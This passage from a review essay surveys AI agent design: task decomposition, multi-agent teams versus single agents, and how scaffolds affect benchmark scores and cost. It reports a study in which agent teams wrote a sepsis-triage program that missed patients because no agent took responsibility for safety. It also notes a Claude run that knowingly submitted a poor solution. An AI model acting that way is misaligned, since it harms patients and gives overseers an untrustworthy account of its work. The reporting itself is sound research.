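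| Direct answer | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Splitting the problem made GPT-3 about eight times as accurate at depth 1, but it still got nearly everything wrong at depth 3. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 preserved only about a quarter of the accuracy, compared with more than half in EleutherAI's unbranched arithmetic, because each extra level here doubles the number of branches. If *f* is depth 1 and *h* is depth 3, a problem of depth *d* needs 2^*d* − 1 function evaluations (one, three or seven), and a mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong.

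Accuracy falls more slowly with depth than independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, with a 22% chance of success at each evaluation, GPT-3 would have scored about 1.1% at depth 2 and 0.002% at depth 3. The errors were probably correlated, since every call to *f* uses the same coefficients, and a problem with easy numbers is easy at every call.

The experiment may also understate what GPT-3 could do. The sample prompt in the post gives *f*(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the next calculation. Two other examples contain the same kind of mistake. If EleutherAI used these examples in the experiment, the mistakes would have taught GPT-3 to ignore the values it received from earlier steps.

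The usefulness of a tree of calls depends on how reliable each step is. A model that gets 99% of the evaluations right would solve about 93% of the depth 3 problems. Decomposition could therefore work much better with later models than with GPT-3, but it was also less necessary because later models could solve larger problems in a single call.

### Anthropic's research system

Web research divides more naturally than nested arithmetic. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents, which each work on part of the task and report back. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, but the post persuaded him.

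Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents found the answers after the lead agent divided the companies among them, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

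According to the figures that Willison quotes, an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and the team uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Still, one agent can't easily use that many, because its context window holds only 200,000 tokens, while a team can read more by using separate windows.

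Engineers set the roles of leader and subagent in advance, but the lead model chose how to split each question. Early versions did this badly, starting 50 subagents for simple queries, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic improved the results mainly by rewriting the prompts. The lead agent now gives each subagent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. It usually starts three to five subagents at once. Running them and their tools in parallel cuts the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

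### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and holding the computing budget constant. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team does some of both. The table shows the single agents' average score on each of six tests and the relative change from that score for the best and worst kinds of team.

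| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft, planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

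Averaged over all the tests and teams, the effect was −0.3%.

Whether agents can work independently explains the two extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news about it. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory check to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. The messages between them used up tokens that the single agent could spend on reasoning.

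Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own results fit this rule loosely. Decentralised teams gained a little on WorkBench even though single agents were well above the threshold, and teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench even though single agents were below it. Whether the task can be divided seems a better guide to whether extra agents will help. The two coding tests used only 20 problems for each combination of model and team, so their small differences could be due to chance.

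An orchestrator also limited the damage from mistakes. Independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4, on a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Final results differed far less, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* reports a similar result from April 2026. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela at Stanford found that a single agent matched or beat a team of agents with the same computing budget.

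### The case for one agent

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the best-known argument against teams of agents. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, with one making the background and the other making the bird. The background looks like a Mario game, and the bird doesn't match it.

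Giving both agents the full history of the project would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Every action involves small decisions about style or structure that nobody writes down, and agents working at the same time can't see each other's decisions. Yan therefore preferred to have the work done in sequence, with all earlier work visible to the agent that continues it. This fills the context window sooner, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress the history. Yan accepted subagents that only read, for example to search a codebase, because they make no decisions that could conflict.

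The argument is strong for software, where the parts have to fit together, but weak for a list of board members, where one company's entry doesn't constrain the next. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2025, noting that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. It later warned that some teams had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*).

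In April 2026, ten months after arguing against multi-agent systems, Cognition reported that a narrower class of them now worked. In these systems, several agents can contribute ideas, but only one makes changes. ZenML's summary of the article, *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, says that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, 58% of them severe. Other Cognition systems use a hierarchy of agents for jobs that last a week. These results show that companies can use such systems, but they include no comparison with a single agent. Cognition still has difficulty training models to delegate and to communicate with one another.

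Claude Code has a similar structure. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the main agent edits files and runs commands, and sends subagents to search a large codebase or look into separate questions in the background. Each subagent returns a short report, which keeps the details of the search out of the main agent's context. Anthropic recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. It also suggests dividing work by the information each agent needs rather than by the type of work, which is how a bureaucracy with job titles would divide it.

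Kokotajlo's reviewer is also part of one of the most widely deployed arrangements, in which one agent produces work and another checks it and sends it back if necessary. The reviewer needs specific criteria, because it tends to approve everything if told only to check whether the work is good.

### When nobody checks the whole

In factored cognition, workers answer their questions without knowing the overall purpose. A November 2026 experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

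One job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would reach 95%, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

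The teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference by 84%, to 3.9 points. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains the difference, but not proof, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access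 to the outcome of each run.

Having coders review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

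On another task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference on this task. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from how the same model behaves alone or how a team of that model behaves on a different task. All five models were versions of Claude.

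The experiment suggests that checking each piece of a system may not make the whole safe. Each module could do what the manager asked while the finished program sent sick patients home. In Christiano's method, a person is in charge of the whole because they combine the answers at every level. A system that automates that role needs a replacement for it, such as the coder responsible for safety.

### Letting the model write the division

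EleutherAI's programmers decided in advance how to split every problem. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, the model makes that decision by writing a program:

1. The scaffold stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python environment. It tells the model how long the text is, shows it a short extract and explains how to read the rest.
2. The model writes code that inspects the text and cuts it into pieces.
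3. The code calls a language model on each piece and stores the answers in other variables.
4. The model sees a short extract of the output and writes more code if necessary.
5. The loop ends when the code stores a final answer.

Suppose the prompt contains 5,000 questions and the task is to count how many are about a place. A few lines of code can call a model to label each question, then count the labels exactly. An agent that has to write out every request to a subagent would run out of space long before it finished.

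Zhang and colleagues tested this on OOLONG, a set of tasks much like that one. They also used OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version that requires comparing the entries with each other. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call another model from it. At depth 1 its code can call other models, and at greater depths those models also get a code environment.

| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
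|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved with every extra level, especially on the harder task, but Qwen3-Coder got worse after the first. It made many more errors in its code, and each added level gave an error another place to spoil the result, much as in EleutherAI's tree. On multiple-choice questions about large codebases, Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 without calling other models and 44.0 at depth 3. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other open models, warns of redundant calls, long delays and explosive token use.

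Models don't always divide a task well. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, recursive calls raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints from the researchers about how to split the problems raised the overall score to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. Training can also improve how models divide tasks. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28.3% across the four main tests.

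In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) argues more broadly that today's networks can do far more than people get out of them, and that the language models of the near future will be what engineers now call scaffolds. Zhang defines a language model as anything that takes in text and produces text with some probability, so a program that calls a network a thousand times before it answers also counts.

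This is partly a matter of definition and partly a prediction that better ways of calling a network will bring large gains that training a bigger network alone won't. Results on long documents support the prediction, but tests with equal budgets show that extra calls often add nothing. Zhang still expects training to matter, and favours training models to call themselves.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that does this without writing code. The model opens a call by producing a special marker followed by a question. A new context starts with only that question, and when the model finishes there, only the answer returns to the original context. The model's weights now determine whether to divide the work, and the scaffold is reduced to a simple program that switches between contexts.

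### Drexler's second look

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture of AI as a collection of services had held up well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can use prompts or further training to give a general model a narrow role.

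He conceded more on general agents. In 2019 he had argued that such an agent would have to pack many functions into one very complicated system. Language models weakened that argument considerably, and he now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed and that somebody would probably build them. He still saw no good reason to prefer them to a set of task-focused systems. He also expected the leading systems to combine several models, even for work that involved only language.

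By late 2026, that last expectation looks right, but the components are mostly general models. Anthropic's research system paired a large Claude model with a smaller one, and Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 delegate to GPT-5-mini. In both cases, the helper was a cheaper general model. Specialized models are still used in supporting jobs, such as Cognition's model for compressing histories. Some code editors have used a small model to apply changes that a larger one describes, and Yan blames this arrangement for faulty edits when the description leaves something out.

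Drexler's safety advice is harder to assess. He recommended that competing critics, different from one another, look for flaws in proposed solutions. The safety reviewers in the sepsis experiment often failed to bring the work back up to the single agent's standard, but they were all copies of the model whose work they reviewed.

Engineers have **kept** Ought's small, separate questions for web research and long documents, though they use them to save context and rarely to let a person check each piece. Laboratories **bypassed** recording how people split questions and training a model to imitate them, because they got capable models by rewarding results. Amplification is **not yet built** as a dependable way to supervise answers that nobody can judge directly. Engineers have **kept** Kokotajlo's bureaucracies in a smaller form, usually a lead agent with a few helpers and sometimes a reviewer.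 Models that decide when and how to delegate have partly **absorbed** the job of designing these bureaucracies. Engineers have mostly **bypassed** Drexler's separately built specialists, since one general model can fill many roles, but have **kept** his layer that assigns tasks and coordinates the results.

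## How much comes from the model and how much from the program around it

In spring 2023, two open-source programs combined most of the blueprints' parts around GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT at the end of March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI a few days later. Both quickly became famous, but neither could reliably finish a job. The agents of late 2026 do far more, often with simpler loops, so better models seem to account for most of the improvement. Yet several studies from 2026 found that changing only the program around the model can move an agent's score by more than 20 points, or its cost by a factor of up to 100.

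### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

AutoGPT asked the user for a role and up to five goals, such as researching a market and saving a report. It then ran a loop:

1. The program sent GPT-4 the goals, a list of commands, recent events and some passages retrieved from memory.
2. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format with its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command.
3. The user approved the command, unless they had switched approval off.
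4. The program ran the command, which could search the web, read a page, write a file, execute Python code or start another GPT agent.
5. The program saved the result and began again.

This design includes written reasoning, tools, memory and division of labour, but not tree search. GPT-4 also lacked the reinforcement learning on long tasks that later models received.

BabyAGI was a much shorter script built around three prompts. One had the model carry out the first task on a list, another had it propose new tasks based on the result, and a third had it put the list in order. The script kept past results in a searchable store. The first version had no tools, so the model could only respond to a task by writing text. For example, it could write a market research report but couldn't look anything up for it.

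Users kept running into the same problems. AutoGPT repeated searches it had already done, drifted from its goal and ran up large bills. GPT-4's standard context window held 8,192 tokens, so a few web pages could push earlier work out of it. In step 2, the model criticized the plan it had just made, and it often missed the flaws. BabyAGI had no natural stopping point because every finished task produced more tasks.

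The first scores were as poor as this suggests. GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, appeared in November 2023 with results for AutoGPT:

| | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person selected | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
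| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT's loop helped a little on the easiest questions and not at all on the others. GPT-4 did much better when a person chose its tools for each question, so deciding what to do next was a large part of the difficulty.

Other tests gave similar results. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% and people completed 78.2%. On SWE-bench, Claude 2 fixed 1.96% of the bugs, but it wrote each fix in one pass from files a search program had picked out, rather than working as an agent.

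### What changed by late 2026

OpenAI now uses agents in its own research. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the agents produced more than three days of research output for every day OpenAI's human staff worked. The figure comes from OpenAI's own account and measures output, not how often an agent finishes a task without help.

The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a more concrete example. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own installation, which contained the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public.

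Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he knew the program extremely well. The rewrite also needed more than a strong model in a simple loop. Willison highlights its dynamic workflows, trial runs and adversarial review, in which some agents look for faults in the work of others. Kokotajlo's bureaucracies had similar parts. AutoGPT could also start helpers and criticise its own plans, but nobody could have used it to rewrite half a million lines.

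Researchers still use GAIA, so its scores allow a more direct comparison with 2023. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five recent models on its two easier levels. At Level 2, where AutoGPT had scored 0.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% with a scaffold that first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some of this improvement may come from better web tools, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training, since they are public. Even so, the scaffold can't explain most of the rise from 0.4% to 56%, because ReAct is a simpler loop than AutoGPT's.

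METR's measurements also suggest that the models account for most of the change. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, and it doubled about every seven months. METR has made most of these measurements with a few general scaffolds, so increasingly elaborate programs can't explain the growth. Some of it may still come from tuning the scaffolds. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting scaffolds to two of the models and less on the others.

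### One model in several scaffolds

The comparison over time shows little about how much a scaffold matters for a given model today. To measure that, researchers have to change the scaffold while keeping the model the same. Earlier studies of agent behaviour often changed both. *Inside the Scaffold* points out that some gave each agent a different model, so nobody could tell whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference.

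Starace compared three scaffolds on the same models and questions. The first was ReAct. The second, planner-actor-rater, had one role split up the task, another carry out the steps, and a third review progress. The third, planner-executor, had the model write a complete plan without tools, then gave the plan to a fresh context with access to tools. Every model made three attempts at each question. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points.

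| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. That was true of the Claude models on the easy questions, but at Level 2 the strongest Claude model had the largest gap of all.

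The 28 points are a shaky estimate of what the loop itself contributes. Many of the Claude runs, mostly those with the two planning scaffolds, ended in a technical fault on Anthropic's side, and the table leaves them out. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus at Level 2 is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. Instead of a search tool, it had a browser that the model had to operate page by page. For Opus, the two planning scaffolds had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so the difference in tools could account for much of that advantage.

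The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is a fairer test. With Gemini at Level 2, the simpler planner-executor scored 86.0% and the planner-actor-rater 75.2%, which is still a large gap. With Haiku at Level 1, however, the planner-executor was clearly the worst scaffold, scoring 22.6%.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, which probably exaggerates the benefit of a planning step. A reasoning model already writes a plan and checks it before acting, so a scaffold that adds those steps helps less. The experiment shows that planning scaffolds can help models that don't reason at length first, but people usually turn reasoning on for hard tasks.

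METR found no clear advantage for the best-known commercial scaffolds over its own. People had asked why METR used its own general scaffolds when companies had put so much work into theirs. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with earlier runs of the same models in METR's scaffolds. Those earlier runs used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals.

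The researcher resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

Claude Code and Codex were at some disadvantage in this test because their developers expect a person to check in, and nobody was available to answer during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its own four-step plan to the end, noticed that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* contrasts METR's finding with a common view among users that GPT models work better in Codex than elsewhere.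 Both could be right, since most users work interactively and METR's agents worked alone.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tested 35 releases of the scaffold Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same Qwen model. The model solved between 23% and 39% of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, depending on the release, with no significant trend across releases. One of the earliest releases had one of the highest scores.

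Part of that 16-point range is due to chance. Each release attempted every task twice, and the two attempts had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. With that much randomness, the scores of 35 identical releases would span about ten points. Some updates probably did make the agent better or worse, but by less than the range suggests. The study also used one fairly small model throughout, so if the developers were adapting later releases to newer models, the results would not show the benefit.

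### Scaffolds change the cost more than the score

Qwen Code's success rate stayed flat while its token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt grew by about 8% and the number of turns by 18%, and these increases compounded because the scaffold resends the growing history on every turn. One update raised token use by 52% without changing the share of tasks solved. It passed all the project's automatic tests because none of them measured token use.

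Vats and Golev found the same contrast between token use and success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which compared two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Each scaffold also tended to fail in its own way with both models. For example, one got stuck in idle loops and another ran out of turns.

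The largest cost differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of agents' cost and performance. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, August 2026) analysed its results for 18 models. HAL usually runs a model both in a general scaffold, where the model acts by writing Python code, and in one made for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in AI cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal roughly two years of progress.

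On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one made some models cheaper and more accurate, and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that had the model debug its own code improved accuracy and lowered the cost for every model. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy on average, though some did so only by using many more tokens. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

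A scaffold that never raises an agent's score on a single run can still improve its results on a fixed budget by using fewer tokens. An agent that needs a fortieth of the tokens can make forty attempts for the same money, which helps if there is a way to identify the right answer.

### Why the shares of variance disagree

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the language model or the scaffold explains more of the variation in results. They started with a regression that predicts accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which explained about half of the variation (adjusted *R*² = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

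This result depends on the control for cost. Better models usually cost more per token, so the cost of a run already partly reflects which model produced it. The analysis therefore attributes to the model only the differences in performance that cost doesn't explain. This helps a buyer decide whether the choice of model or scaffold matters more for performance at a given price. It can't show that the scaffold matters more for what an agent can do when there is no limit on cost.

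Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of HAL results without controlling for cost. The set had 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as different models. Across all nine benchmarks, the probability that models varied more than scaffolds was about 50%, so the data favoured neither factor. However, there was an 84% probability that changing the scaffold did more than changing the model to alter which tasks an agent solved. A scaffold can thus help with some tasks and hurt on others while the total score stays about the same.

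The choice of models affects such shares even more than controlling for cost does. In the invented results below, the better scaffold adds ten points to every model's score.

| Model | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| C | 58 | 68 | 63 |
| D | 62 | 72 | 67 |
| E (newest) | 66 | 76 | 71 |

The scaffold's share of the variance is

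σ²(scaffold) / (σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model)).

Each scaffold is five points above or below the average, so σ²(scaffold) = 5² = 25. If a study tests only C, D and E, the model variance is 10.7 and the scaffold's share is 25/35.7, or 70%. If it tests all five models, the model variance is 544 and the scaffold's share falls to 25/569, or 4%. The scaffolds are the same in both cases, but the two added models are weak, which raises the model variance.

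Including a bad scaffold can raise the scaffold's share in the same way. If the plain scaffold had no tools and scored 40 points below the better one for every model, the scaffold's share among C, D and E would be 97%. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the general scaffold they used as a baseline, and that many other scaffolds would look far better compared with one that lacked tool calls.

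A narrow sample may also explain a conflict within the HAL results. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers, Gundlach and colleagues compared models in the benchmark's own scaffold and in Claude Code. The rankings were negatively correlated, so models that did well in one scaffold tended to do worse in the other. Yet Hardy and colleagues found that, of the nine benchmarks, this one had the most consistent rankings across scaffolds. The Claude Code results come from Claude models, which are fairly close in ability, so small differences could reverse their order. Hardy and colleagues used all 34 models that HAL had tested on the benchmark, and their wider range of ability makes the rankings less likely to change between scaffolds.

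According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the model explained more of the variation than the agent design did in Exgentic, a comparison of five designs and five models on six benchmarks. None of the designs had been customised for a particular benchmark, which removes one source of large scaffold effects. The design still made a difference for individual models.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found the opposite. Their agents had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the reasoning format, the instructions for checking, the time limit and the size of the model. Information had the largest effect, ahead of model size. But all three models came from one family, Qwen3.5, and the most informative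 prompt contained a full recipe for the task. Such a recipe may make up for a weaker model, but only if someone already knows how to do the task.

Wiedmann and colleagues also had enough runs, over 18,000, to measure how much scores varied by chance. Differences between repeated runs of an identical set-up accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. Small studies with one run per task can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the model or the scaffold.

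### Instructions that a model has but doesn't follow

If models become able to plan, search and check by themselves, a scaffold that does these things should gradually become less useful. Rodionov tested this with a Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. A plain version of the agent was free to organise its work in any way. A specialised version came with a procedure for managing levels and attempts, but no extra information about the games.

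The specialised version did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out why, Rodionov moved one decision, resetting a game after losing, from the model to the program. The model in the plain agent already had instructions about this but didn't use them reliably. When the program did the reset automatically, the plain agent made up about 34% to 60% of the gap.

Changing one instruction also helped. Rodionov encouraged the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. The program then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal and no new advice. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The agent did better in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but results on command-line tasks hardly changed. The improved agent used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking.

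Wiedmann and colleagues found a similar gap between instructions and behaviour when they tried to get agents to check their own answers. Asking for a check in the prompt had little effect, even when the prompt told the agents not to submit without convincing evidence. Giving them a dedicated checking tool changed their behaviour substantially.

These results suggest that guaranteeing a step happens every time is a more durable purpose for a scaffold than supplying knowledge the model lacks. If a model performs a step 95% of the time, the guarantee matters little in a short task but a great deal in one with a hundred steps, and it is easy to add. A better model may be reliable enough without it, but GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't in Rodionov's experiments on these games.

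In some of Rodionov's earlier work on the same games, a stronger model or more reasoning effort often improved results more than switching between versions of the scaffold. But all of those versions included the specialised procedure, so the comparison couldn't show how much the procedure itself helped.

### Training a model inside its own scaffold

All these comparisons treat the model and the scaffold as separate parts that researchers can combine freely. But when a laboratory uses its own scaffold during reinforcement learning, training also reinforces behaviour that depends on that scaffold's prompt, tools and compaction method. Engineers can also change the scaffold to suit the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* lists Claude among the models that developers reportedly optimise for particular scaffolds.

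An invented example shows why this makes the original question hard to answer. Two laboratories each train a model in their own scaffold, and a researcher tests all four combinations:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in scaffold 1 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model trained in scaffold 2 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Both models average 65, and so do both scaffolds. An analysis of variance would therefore attribute none of the difference in scores to the model or the scaffold alone. But a customer who picks the wrong combination still loses ten points, because the entire difference comes from how well the two fit together.

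Evidence of such an effect in real products is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and speculated that Anthropic may benefit from developing the two together, but their data can't confirm this. Claude Code and ReAct tied in METR's tests, which suggests that Opus 4.5 could work just as well in a scaffold that nobody had tuned for it. METR tested Codex with the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a coding version that might have used Codex better. The researcher thought that version was unlikely to more than double the time horizon.

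A clearer example is SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model that its developers fine-tuned for the SWE-agent scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested it and the original model on writing a missing piece of a program. With ten steps in the scaffold, the fine-tuned model did better than the original. Both models did better without the scaffold, and the fine-tuned one no longer had an advantage. The fine-tuned model needed up to 75 steps in the scaffold to match its own performance without the scaffold. The training had apparently taught it to operate the scaffold better, but not to write better code on this task.

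The same problem affects leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably each HAL benchmark ranks complete agents, and how reliably it ranks the models inside them, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete agents, the results ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. For models, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding tasks wouldn't do much for the lower scores. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

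σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(fit)/*n*),

where σ²(fit) measures how much a model's standing depends on the scaffold it runs in, and *n* is the number of scaffolds in the test. If the two variances are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing each model in more scaffolds would help more.

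Joint training also makes ablations harder to interpret. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with a memory tool, and the score falls when researchers remove the tool. The score may have fallen because the tool does something the model can't do alone, or only because the model learned to rely on it during training. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train a second model without the tool and compare the two complete agents. Few groups outside the large laboratories can afford to do that with a leading model.

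## How accurate the forecasts were, and what that says about forecasting designs

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), one reader graded the first three years of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, 2022 to 2024. The reader picked 35 predictions from the text and scored each 0 if it was wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was right. This took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick web search in doubtful cases.

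| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

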